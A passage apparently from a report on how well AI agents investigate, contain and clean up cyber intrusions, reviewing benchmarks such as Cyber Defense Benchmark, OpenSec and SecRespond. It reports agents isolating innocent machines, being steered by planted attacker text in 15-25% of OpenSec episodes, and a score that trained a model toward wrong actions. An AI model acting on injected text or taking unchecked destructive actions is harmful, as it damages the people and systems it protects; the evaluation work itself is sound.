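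Memory could also distort the findings about budgets, because a model that already knows half the answers needs few searches and gains little from a larger budget. Memory can't fully explain the low-cost runs, though, since Fable 5 remembered little and still made the fewest tool calls of any model, about three per question. Kassianik and colleagues recommend controlling for memory in any public test of investigation. They present their budget finding as a lesson in test design rather than a judgment of whether agents are ready for real work.

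### A hundred thousand records and no question

Simbian, a company that sells AI agents for security operations, built a threat-hunting test that gives agents none of this help. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) describes the first version, from April 2026. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 records from Windows machines and must list the exact time of every malicious event.

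The attacks come from public recordings of 106 real attack procedures. A simulator combines them into campaigns, shifts the times and changes the names of machines and users, so an agent can't rely on having seen the recordings. The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a public format. Chona and colleagues group the events by tactic, the attacker's goal at that moment, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. The tactics come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

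Chona and colleagues ran five models on 26 campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the evidence for every tactic, which the researchers call the minimum for leaving an agent unsupervised. Opus 4.6 found at least half for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not do so for any.

A few days later, Simbian published results for 11 models. Opus 4.6 still came first, ahead of the newer Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports an updated score for Opus 4.6 of 4.49% of malicious events found, at an average cost of $17.98 per run. GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19. Opus 4.6 found about three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash at roughly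 95 times the cost.

Some models also stopped before using all 50 of their queries because they judged the hunt complete. MiniMax-2.5 did the same when searching web applications for missing access checks.

### Is 3.8% too harsh?

The share of events flagged is a harsh measure because the test's limits keep it low. The Indian Express' *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* reports that an agent saw only ten records at a time, so with 50 queries it could view at most 500 in full. Opus 4.6 flagged 113 malicious events on average. If that was about 4.5% of the total, a typical campaign contained roughly 2,500. Even an agent whose every query returned only malicious records would have found about 20% of them.

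This estimate assumes that the agent had to see a record before it could report it. A query might combine many timestamps in one row, so the ceiling could be higher. Even so, the searches were much better than the headline figure makes them look. Opus 4.6 saw at most 500 records in each run, and on average 159 of them were malicious. That is nearly one in three, compared with about one in 40 in the whole database.

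The agent also left 46 of the 159 malicious events it saw out of its report. Including them would have raised its score only to about 6%, so it never saw most of the events it missed.

An analyst would not normally list every event. If an intruder tries 1,000 passwords against one account, the logs may hold 1,000 nearly identical records. The analyst needs to notice the attempt, identify the account and find out whether a password worked, and could report the records with a single query that matches them all. An agent that found only one of the records might understand the attack and still score 0.1%.

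Simbian's second measure, coverage, handles this better. It averages the share of evidence found for each tactic, so a tactic with few records counts as much as one with thousands. Suppose one tactic leaves ten records and another leaves 990. An agent that finds nine records from the first tactic and ten from the second has flagged 1.9% of all records, but its coverage is about 45%.

In the test of 11 models, Opus 4.6 had 46% coverage and GPT-5 had 17%. Both measures describe the same runs, which may explain why Simbian's founder, Ambuj Kumar, told The Indian Express that the best model had found 44 or 45 things in 100 and told MSSP Alert that it had scored 4.49%. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports that Opus 4.6's results ranged from 63% for the stage where the attacker prepares tools and accounts to 25% for the stage where the attacker gathers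 data before stealing it. The data-gathering stage matters more to the furniture company, which has to tell its customers what the intruder took.

The 3.8% figure exaggerates how badly the agents did, but they also did poorly on the more generous measure. The best agent missed more than half of the evidence for a typical tactic, and every model missed some kinds of attack completely. The answer key comes from detection rules, so an ordinary program running the same rules would probably find most of the events on it, along with some harmless ones. The test is therefore good evidence that these models hunt poorly from raw logs alone, but weaker evidence that a company with normal detection software would miss the same attacks.

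Simbian has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software to provide what it says the models lack. It claims 95% accuracy in its customers' systems when it surrounds models with that software, but does not explain in its announcement what it counted. The models tested were also from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Handing a model the right few minutes of logs

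Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues tested something between these two in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (June 2026). They gave the model a short stretch of logs they had already chosen and told it to find one kind of activity, so it didn't have to search for the logs itself.

The four tasks are to judge whether an alert is a real attack, and to find persistence (changes that let an intruder keep their access), movement to other machines, and data leaving the system. The 51 scenarios come from the researchers' own virtual machines and from OpTC, a large public set of logs from DARPA. Some contain an attack and others only normal activity, including five stretches that an existing detector had wrongly flagged as attacks.

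Raw logs can be too bulky for this approach. In one scenario, three minutes of activity produced 1,782,760 lines. The researchers used a standard tool to reduce them to 3,189 lines, each recording which program did what to which file or address. They then gave the logs to the model in blocks of 400 lines and combined its answers. A model working this way can't connect events in different blocks.

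The table shows the results on the OpTC logs for the three tasks that require more than a yes-or-no answer. All five models are from 2025.

| Model | Movement between machines (19 events) | Persistence (4 events) | Data theft (2 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 found, 3 false reports | 3 found, 3 false | 2 found, 0 false |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 found, 12 false | 3 found, 7 false | 2 found, 0 false |
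| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 found, 33 false | 4 found, 34 false | 2 found, 22 false |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 found, 30 false | 3 found, 22 false | 2 found, 10 false |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 found, 15 false | 2 found, 18 false | 2 found, 4 false |

Data theft was the easiest to spot, although two events are too few to show how much easier. On the researchers' own machines, three of the five models found all five thefts. Movement between machines was the hardest to spot. It often looks like ordinary administration, where one machine logs in to another and runs a command, and the model saw only a short stretch of activity from one machine. Activity on the second machine might show whether the movement was part of an attack, but finding it requires a search.

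Gemini 2.5 Flash made 30 false reports of movement in logs that cover only about eight minutes of activity. At that rate, it would make more than 200 false reports on an hour of logs from one machine, and more across the furniture company, which has more than one machine. Anand and colleagues divide the false reports by the number of log lines, which makes them look rare, at 0.05% of 61,121 lines.

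On the alert task, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected all five OpTC attacks but also flagged 116 of 145 blocks of harmless logs as malicious. GPT-5 detected the same five with 12 false alarms. Most of the models' errors in this study were false alarms, whereas the simple agents in ALERT-BENCH missed at least two in five attacks. The instructions may partly explain the false alarms, since asking a model to look for theft in a block of logs suggests that there is theft to find. Anand and colleagues also found that unusual file names and bursts of activity triggered false alarms.

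The larger models weren't consistently better. On shortened versions of the researchers' own logs, the best small model beat or nearly matched the best large one on three of the four tasks, and was clearly worse only on data theft. When a model identified an attack correctly, its explanation usually covered the important behaviour without adding false details. An analyst could use these explanations to check findings quickly, but would first have to get through the false findings.

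### How much the questions help

Comparing 93.9% on BOTS with 3.8% on the Cyber Defense Benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of giving an agent a specific question. The scores come from different models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 respectively. A BOTS question needs one fact, while the Cyber Defense Benchmark requires finding thousands of events. BOTS is also old enough that models may have memorized it, while Simbian changed the recordings in the Cyber Defense Benchmark to prevent this.

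Opus 4.8 made about 200 tool calls to work through all the BOTS questions, which cover two attacks, at a cost of just under $10. Opus 4.6 was limited to 50 queries per hunt, which gave it fewer chances to look for evidence. Its hunts cost more, at nearly $18 each, so lower spending doesn't explain its lower score.

Comparisons within a single test are more informative. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) introduces CyberTeam, a set of 30 tasks that run from identifying the attacker to responding to the incident. The paper compares models that reasoned freely with models that followed a fixed sequence of steps, each using a defined operation and building on earlier ones. The fixed sequence gave better results, which supports the idea that structure helps even when the tasks stay the same.

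An earlier Simbian test also suggests that models do better when an investigation is broken into defined tasks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard* describes a test in which Simbian's software divided each alert investigation this way. Every model completed between 61% and 67% of the tasks. Those models were older than the ones that failed the hunt, so using newer models did not make up for the lack of defined tasks. However, the two tests use different data and scores, and Simbian sells the software that defined the tasks.

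In BOTS runs without tools, where the models could not see any logs, supplying the earlier questions and answers raised Sol's score from 50.5% to 77.2% and Terra's from 18.4% to 39.3%. Some of the models' success on later questions must therefore come from this supplied information rather than from investigation. Nobody has run the comparison that would settle the size of this effect, in which one model investigates the same fresh intrusion with and without questions and earns credit for each step it reconstructs.

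This affects which jobs the furniture company gives an agent. A current agent would probably find the answer if asked which machines the developer's account had logged in to since 1:50. If asked only whether anyone had broken in, it might stop after a few searches and report that it had found nothing wrong. The people who wrote the BOTS questions already knew what the attackers had done, but the company's analysts would have to work out the right questions during the investigation.

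## Can agents contain a breach and clean up after it?

An agent that investigates a break-in badly gives the analyst a wrong account, but one that responds badly can do damage itself, because it acts on machines and accounts that people are using. Isolating the furniture company's web server takes a foothold from the intruder but also stops customers from using the shop. Disabling the developer's stolen account also locks out the developer, who may be the person best able to repair the photo reader.

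Doing too little is also dangerous. Resetting the developer's password doesn't remove persistence, such as an extra administrator account or a scheduled task that restarts the intruder's program every night, so the company could declare the incident over while the intruder still has a way in. A responder therefore has to stop everything the intruder controls and leave everything else running, often while the intruder is still active.

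### Containing the innocent along with the guilty

*OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) tests containment in a simulated company where one language model attacks and the model under test defends. The attacker sends a deceptive email, uses the login it steals, moves to another machine, reaches some data and tries to copy it out. The defender has 15 steps to stop the attack. It can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Its containment score depends on what it does, not on what it claims in its final report.

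Barnes ran four models for 40 episodes each. The fourth column below follows from the two before it.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes where the model acted | Containment actions backed by evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
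| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

An episode counts as a wrong containment if the agent acted against at least one innocent machine, account or domain. Most individual actions were correct, with roughly four wrong ones for every ten right ones. Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted, but doesn't give a rate for each model. Barnes concludes that the models can detect an attack but lack restraint.

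Barnes calls Sonnet 4.5 partially calibrated because it had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment, but that is mostly because it acted least often. It took containment action in 25 of 40 episodes, and in 18 of those 25 it hit an innocent target, about the same share as DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 3. In the other 15 episodes it contained nothing, and the attacker was free to continue.

The fifth column shows the evidence-gated action rate, Barnes's term for the share of containment actions for which the agent had already fetched trusted evidence about that target. Suppose the agent reads a log showing that the developer's account is compromised, then isolates the developer's laptop and a warehouse computer. If it never looked up the warehouse computer, the second action fails this test, even if the agent had read about other things.

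Agents that waited longer to act were not much better at checking their targets. Sonnet 4.5 first acted at step 10.6 on average and GPT-5.2 at step 4.1, but their evidence rates were almost the same. DeepSeek 3.2 checked its targets most often and, when it acted, was the least likely to target something innocent. With only four models and so few episodes, this is weak evidence that checking helped.

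OpenSec's overall score hides these errors. An agent gains one point for a correct containment, loses half a point for a wrong one, and loses nothing directly for failing to contain the attack. Under these rules alone, isolating a machine raises the expected score whenever the chance that it is compromised is above one in three. The total penalty for wrong actions is also capped. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest overall score despite wrong containments in 65% of its episodes, and Sonnet 4.5 got the lowest. Barnes warns against using the score alone to decide whether a model is ready for real work.

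Barnes also trained a small Qwen model with this scoring system. The trained model acted in only 75% of episodes. It contained the right target in 47.5% of all episodes and a wrong one in 70%. Barnes suggests that the model may first need to learn from examples of successful responses.

Some of the evidence a responder reads comes from the attacker, so OpenSec's emails and logs include planted text meant to steer the agent. Crude attempts rarely worked, but text that fitted the context of the incident influenced the agent's actions in 15% to 25% of episodes, depending on the model. An agent that acts on such text could be tricked into cutting off a healthy machine.

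These results are probably better evidence of the kind of mistake agents make than of how often they would make it in a real company. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Barnes describes only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty level used, so the 40 episodes may include repeats. There was no human comparison, and all four models are now old.

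### Cleaning up one compromised machine

After containment, someone has to find everything the intruder changed and decide how to undo it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on this work. The researchers set up ten cloud machines, broke into each one with a complete attack, and saved a copy of its disk. The agent gets the copy with the security alerts and scan results, and writes reports on the intrusion, the machine's weaknesses and the steps needed to repair it.

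Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts. The rest left changes on the disk that the agent had to find for itself. Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, such as a malicious file or a hidden scheduled task. For each checkpoint, an agent can earn up to three detection marks, for finding the problem, supporting the finding with evidence and tracing its cause. It can also earn two planning marks, for a correct repair step and a complete plan.

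Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 23 models in the same harness, and the table shows six of them. The intruder's tools include malicious programs, files and network addresses. Persistence covers the ways the intruder could get back in.

| Model | Detection, overall | Planning, overall | Detection of the intruder's tools | Detection of persistence | Planning for persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
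| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 85.4% | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | 86.0% | 72.1% | 45.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 75.6% | 58.8% | 88.4% | 66.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 78.4% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 65.2% | 48.7% | 24.1% |

Opus 4.7 had the highest average score over detection and planning, at 72.4%. That average excludes one machine the model refused to work on. Counting the refusal as zero would lower the average to about 65%, below Opus 4.6 at 68%. No model handled any of the ten machines completely.

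Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. Some of this gap comes from the test's design, because an agent can't plan the removal of something it hasn't found. But GPT-5.5 detected problems nearly as well as the leading models and planned much worse than they did, so missed detections don't explain the whole gap. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the plans were usually incomplete rather than wrong. An agent would correctly advise stopping a malicious program or deleting a file, but leave out replacing the leaked passwords, blocking the program's connection to the attacker, or checking that the company's own services still worked.

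Every model also detected the intruder's tools more often than the ways back in (persistence), with averages of 75.4% and 58.8% across all models. A running malicious program uses the processor and the network, so it tends to set off an alert that the agent can follow. A scheduled task that will start the program next Tuesday may give no sign until then, so an agent can find it only by checking every place such a task could be. Agents were still much better at detecting persistence than the ordinary disk scanner used for comparison, which scored 2.1%.

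Partly cleaning up a breach can do little good, because the intruder needs only one way back in, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerable page on a website.

### Giving the agent an expert's routine

Wang, Chen and colleagues then gave some models written instructions, based on the experience of professional responders, for searching a machine and organising repairs. The instructions included report templates but no answers from the test. Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning for persistence from 49% to 75%. On one machine, where the intruder had installed cryptocurrency-mining software, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%.

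In these cases, the models therefore probably lacked the habit of working through a full list more than knowledge of how to repair a machine. The templates may account for some of the gain, since an agent that fills in a section on checking the repair is more likely to earn the marks for it. However, with the routine, GLM-5.1's detection fell by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another, possibly because it stopped looking once it had covered the routine's categories.

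Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each graded every report in this test, and the final score is the average of their marks. All three were also among the 23 models tested, though the researchers found no noticeable bias towards a judge's own family of models. Any two judges gave the same mark on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. A human expert marked a sample from 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' marks and came very close to their average, typically differing by 0.15 marks. This is good support for the grading, although only one person did the check.

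The larger limitation is that nobody carried out the plans. The agent worked on a saved copy, so it could not break a live service, and the graders could not see a command fail or the intruder return. The researchers are mainly from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and sells cloud security products, so independent replication would be useful.

### Faster containment of fewer attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated how response would change if an agent's verdict took effect at once. The simulation, from November 2026, used an artificial company with 200 employees and systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Over a day and a half, the company suffered 73 attacks, and its detection software raised alerts on 39 of them. A Gemini model then judged each alert, but Canale does not say which of the two he tested was used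 in this experiment.

The simulation compared three policies. In the first, a person reviewed every alert after a delay drawn from an assumed pattern of working hours. In the second, the system immediately isolated the affected machine or account if the model classified the alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed the alert if the model classified it as benign, and sent the rest to a person. The third policy raised the confidence needed for isolation to 95%.

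| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic, 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Alerts reviewed by people per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16 |
| Automatic actions against harmless activity per day | none | 2 |

Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster, but it stopped 15 fewer attacks. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks. If the model mostly acted on obvious attacks, which a person might also have handled quickly, the speed difference on the same attacks would be smaller. The human median of 28.7 minutes also depends on the assumed delay, and a company with an analyst on duty all night might do better.

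The lost attacks probably have more to do with closing alerts than with isolating machines. The automatic policy acted on about 16 of the 76 alerts a day and sent six to people, which suggests it closed around 54. Only about 33 alerts a day were false alarms, so it must have closed many that concerned real attacks. In Canale's separate triage tests on the same alerts, one model wrongly closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, and the other did so for 17.

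The automatic policy let the model both isolate machines and dismiss alerts. A company could instead let it isolate machines when it was confident, but have people review every other alert, about 60 a day. This would save analysts much less time, but it would probably catch most of the 15 attacks that the automatic policy missed. Canale did not simulate this arrangement.

Two of the 16 actions were wrong, and the error rate would be higher at most real companies, where attacks are rarer. The simulated company faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real organisation of 200 people would. With two wrong actions a day and one real attack a week, a company would cut off 14 innocent machines or accounts for each compromised one. In the simulation, one of the wrong actions isolated an engineer who was dealing with an unrelated emergency.

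Requiring more confidence helped only slightly. The 95% policy took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrong. This may be partly because the models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

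### When acting first is worth the risk

Acting wrongly and acting late both do harm, so a company can work out how sure it needs to be before it lets an agent act alone. Let *p* be the chance that the target really is compromised, *B* the harm prevented by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the harm done by acting against a target that isn't compromised. Acting at once is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

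Suppose an intruder could do $500 of extra damage in the 20 minutes before an analyst looks. Wrongly isolating a warehouse laptop for those 20 minutes costs the furniture company about $20 in lost work, so the agent needs to be only about 4% sure that the intrusion is real. Wrongly isolating the web server on a busy Saturday costs $2,000 in lost sales, so it needs to be 80% sure. At 2:14 in the morning, isolating the server costs less because few customers are shopping, and an intruder could do more damage because an analyst may not look for hours. The company might reasonably let the agent isolate the web server at night but make it ask first during the day.

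These figures leave out less obvious costs. They justify isolating the laptop even if only one escalated alert in 13 is real, but staff who kept losing their connection to false alarms would soon demand that someone switch the system off.

The action matters as much as the evidence. No study has measured how often agents get each kind of action wrong, so the last column below is a judgement based on how easily people can undo the action and how many people it affects.

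| Action | How to undo it | Who suffers if it is wrong | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one employee's laptop | Reconnect it | One person | Automatic, with evidence about that laptop |
| End one employee's sessions and require a new password | The employee logs in again | One person | Automatic, with evidence about that account |
| Block an internet domain that no company system uses | Remove the block | Usually nobody | Automatic, after checking that it is unused |
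| Disable an account that company software uses | Re-enable it and rerun failed jobs | Everyone who relies on that software | A person approves |
| Isolate the web server | Reconnect it, but lost sales may not return | Every customer | A person approves, except perhaps at night |
| Delete files, tasks or accounts | Restore from a backup, if there is one | Depends on what the agent deletes | A person approves after the investigation |

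The evidence requirement works best as a rule in the harness, because the OpenSec models often failed to check their targets when they had the choice. An ordinary program could refuse to isolate a machine until the agent had fetched trusted records about that machine. This rule would have blocked 46% to 63% of the containment actions in OpenSec, depending on the model. Barnes doesn't report how many of those actions were correct, so the rule might also delay some good ones. It would help little if the intruder could write the records, so the evidence should come from a source outside the intruder's control.

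The same program could limit how many machines an agent may isolate in an hour without a person's review. One bad verdict would then take a laptop or two offline rather than the whole warehouse.

Agents are further from being able to clean up alone. Without the written routine, no model reached 50% on planning the removal of persistence, and a person has no quick test for whether the last way back in is gone. The furniture company can avoid part of the problem by rebuilding its web server from a copy made before the break-in, which removes changes on that machine without anyone having to find them. It must still replace the stolen passwords and repair the photo reader, or the intruder could break into the new server the same way.

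## What makes one task easier for an agent than another?

An agent may know equally well how to patch the furniture company's photo reader and how to remove an intruder's scheduled task from the web server, but it gets much faster feedback on the patch. It can open the crashing photograph again and learn within a minute whether the patch worked. After deleting the scheduled task, it may not find out for weeks that there was a second one.

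Seven properties of a task explain much of the variation between stages. A task tends to be easier when:

- an automatic check tells the agent during the work whether an attempt succeeded;
- failed attempts are cheap and the agent can repeat them;
- one success is enough, so the agent does not have to handle every case;
- all the information the agent needs is within its reach;
- the chain of steps is short;
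- no opponent reacts to what the agent does;
- the model had plenty of material to practise on in training.

Each property has exceptions. Several also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one of them.

### A check during the work

If an agent sends a file to a memory checker and sees no crash, it can reject its idea and try another. Without such a check, it may rely on a wrong idea for the rest of the task.

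AISI's briefing *More compute, more capability* compares how much models gain from extra computation on different tasks (covered in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 3 July 2026). Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 25% on software engineering tasks, where an agent can run its code. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, but the tests also differ in other ways, and AISI still lists this as an open question.

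Alert triage fits the explanation, since GPT-4.1 made its verdicts worse when it reviewed them without any new test to run.

Exploitation fits this pattern less well. Capturing a flag is a very clear check, but even the strongest agents failed on most of ExploitGym. An agent without the flag knows it has not succeeded, but not what to change. A crash log is more useful because it identifies a line of code.

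A check can also reward the wrong result. Heldt and colleagues replayed 41 checks from one repair task on several versions of the program, including one that did not work at all. Seven passed the broken version, presumably because a program that does nothing causes no harm. A separate test of the program's functions rejected that version.

### Cheap failures

An agent doesn't need to be reliable at a task when it can fail many times with little consequence. For example, if each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a working exploit, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%.

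The attacker also needs to know which attempt worked. This is obvious when an exploit opens the customer database. If the agent instead wrote 20 accounts of how an intruder got in, each with a 10% chance of being right, two would be right on average. But an analyst with no way to check them would have only a 10% chance of picking a right one.

Two earlier results show the same contrast on a smaller scale. Extra attempts raised GPT-4o's Cybench score because the flag showed which attempt had succeeded. Taking a majority vote across three investigations did not help GPT-4.1 catch more attacks in ALERT-BENCH, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the investigations share.

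Low costs matter most to attackers with many possible targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe a criminal who wants the largest total profit from many victims and doesn't care which ones pay. This criminal can accept a low success rate if each attempt costs little. AISI reported in March 2026 that an attempt at one of its tasks cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so a 10% success rate would mean about $100 per success. Zhuo and colleagues are arguing for a policy and did not measure criminals' profits, but their reasoning applies even to agents that aren't experts.

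The 88% figure assumes that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, which is usually too optimistic. In November 2026, GPT-5.6 exploited 25% of 20 CyberBinGym tasks within three attempts, but independent attempts at its first-try success rate would have reached 31%. In the extreme case, an agent solves the same 10% of tasks every time and never solves the others, so its success rate after 20 attempts is still 10%.

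Some models also gain little from a larger budget. In tests by Shi and colleagues, raising the limit from $5 to $10 per task increased Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 11.0% to 19.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 10.4% to 10.6%.

### One success or every case

An attacker needs only one way into the furniture company, but the company has to close them all, which gets harder as the number of places to fix grows. An agent with a 90% chance of fixing each place repairs all five in the earlier example 59% of the time. If the same mistake appears in ten places, the agent fixes nine on average but all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). To fix all ten 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% in each place.

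Agents also score higher when any success counts, rather than only a particular one. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 repaired some flaw about three times as often as it repaired the one the benchmark had recorded.

A responder cleaning up a compromised machine, by contrast, must find everything, which helps explain why no model handled any machine in SecRespond completely. The test averages 28 checkpoints per machine. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 79% of the detection marks in July 2026. If it had an independent 79% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would pass all 28 on about one machine in 700.

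Repairs show the same problem on a smaller scale. In one pair of runs that Heldt and colleagues compared, both agents stopped the original exploit, but one patch scored full marks and the other scored zero because only the first also blocked the other attacks in the test. Human developers also leave gaps. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that an official fix for AntiSamy, a library that cleans up web content, left a gap that the maintainers closed 13 days later, after two releases had gone out with it.

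Most repairs are easier than the ten-place example, though. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Many flaws are in one place. In cryptography, where one replacement may cover every case, agents did better at repair than at attack.

### Information within reach

An agent can reason only from what it has learned or can look up. A crash log shows it where a flaw is, but the warehouse manager may be the only person who knows why a warehouse worker's account logged in seven times.

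The clearest comparison comes from CyberGym-E2E, where every agent did much better with the crash log than without it. Zhuo and colleagues see a similar pattern across older benchmarks and conclude that agents are better at writing small pieces of code than at analysing large projects. They contrast a best score of 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software repairs, with 28.9% on CyberGym, where the agent has to analyse a whole project to make an input that crashes it.

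However, the same table includes SEC-bench, which tests repairs to security flaws, and the best agent scored only 22.3%. That is lower than the CyberGym score, although a repair usually involves much less code. The benchmarks use different agents and scoring rules, so neither comparison isolates the effect of information.

Agents can also ignore information within their reach, as they did on AgentCyberRange when they took over the company's wiki without searching it properly.

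### The length of the chain

Small chances of error at each step add up over a long task, such as a 32-step attack. Long tasks also use more computation. For 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software engineering tasks, AISI compared the time skilled people take with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. Tasks that take people ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a good deal around this trend.

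A fixed token limit stops agents on the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task agents can handle. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models could complete four in five cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they could complete the same share of tasks that take a person about 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in the estimates was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

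GPT-5.6 Sol also did far worse on whole scenarios than on single network tasks in Irregular's results, which supports this property. But agents sometimes complete long chains, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. In AISI's analysis, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of the tasks, so we cannot rank every task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

### An opponent who reacts

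Source code stays the same during a task, so what an agent learns about it at the start is still true at the end. A live network can change while the agent is working. If the agent is defending the network, an intruder can change course after losing an account, and if the agent is attacking, the security team can cut off a machine it was about to use.

In Heldt and colleagues' tests, agents repaired most of the public flaws when no attacker responded to the repair, but defenders almost always lost when an attacker could read each patch and try again. The two experiments used different flaws and rules, so the attacker is not the only reason for the difference in results.

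Attackers also have trouble when defenders react, as their flat scores on evasion suggest, but some reactions help an agent. On AgentCyberRange, agents coped much better with antivirus software that visibly removed their files than with decoy services that silently recorded their visits. Defenders seem to cause the most difficulty when their reactions are invisible or meant to mislead.

### Practice in training

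AI companies improve models partly by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. According to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, the trainer must be able to restart the task, run many attempts efficiently and reward the good ones automatically (quoted in Willison, 2025). Capture-the-flag puzzles suit this well, but a realistic break-in at a company, with staff, customers and old machines, is much harder to stage thousands of times.

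Some evidence comes from CyberSOCEval, a Meta benchmark of multiple-choice questions about malware logs and reports on attackers, which SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews. Models that spend longer reasoning do much better on maths and coding, but not on this benchmark. Meta's researchers suggest that nobody has trained the models to reason about security analysis, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, agrees.

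In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 did about as well on flaws that became public after its training data ended as on earlier ones. This comparison tests whether remembering particular flaws helps, but not whether practice on similar ones does.

### Will AI master whatever is easy to verify?

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, connects checks with practice. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are the reverse, such as writing an essay full of claims that someone else has to verify. Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, and that the ease of training depends on five conditions:

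- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main reason is that a model learns most when it can make many attempts and get a clear signal from each. He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or tests in advance.

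Capture-the-flag tasks meet the first four conditions, and agents have mastered many of them. The best models failed most Cybench tasks in 2024 but solved all of them by 2026. Exploits are about as easy to check, but agents have improved at them more slowly. In November 2026, GPT-6 Cyber still failed just over half of ExploitGym, by OpenAI's own count. Wei expects solvable problems that meet all five conditions to fall within a few years, so these failures don't refute him yet. His argument is also hard to refute because he limits it to solvable tasks, and some ExploitGym flaws may be impossible to exploit.

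Some tasks, such as triage, can be easy to verify in training but not at work. ALERT-BENCH uses recordings of a staged attack, so its researchers know which alerts came from the attack, and a program can grade a verdict at once. A developer could use many such recordings to train an agent. The furniture company has no answer key for this morning's alerts, and the same log entry can be routine there and suspicious elsewhere. Wei's argument suggests that triage agents will improve if someone builds enough good recordings, but it does not show that what they learn will carry over to every company.

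The quality of the check also matters. OpenSec's containment score can reward isolating a machine that is probably healthy, so it fails Wei's condition that the check should match the quality of the solution. The small model Barnes trained on this score hit innocent targets in more episodes than it hit the right one. This suggests an automatic score can be easy to compute and still train the wrong behaviour.

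### How the stages compare

The table describes each stage as an agent would encounter it at a real company. "Yes" means the property makes the work easier. Cells marked (j) are judgements, and the others follow from the nature of the task or from test results in earlier sections.

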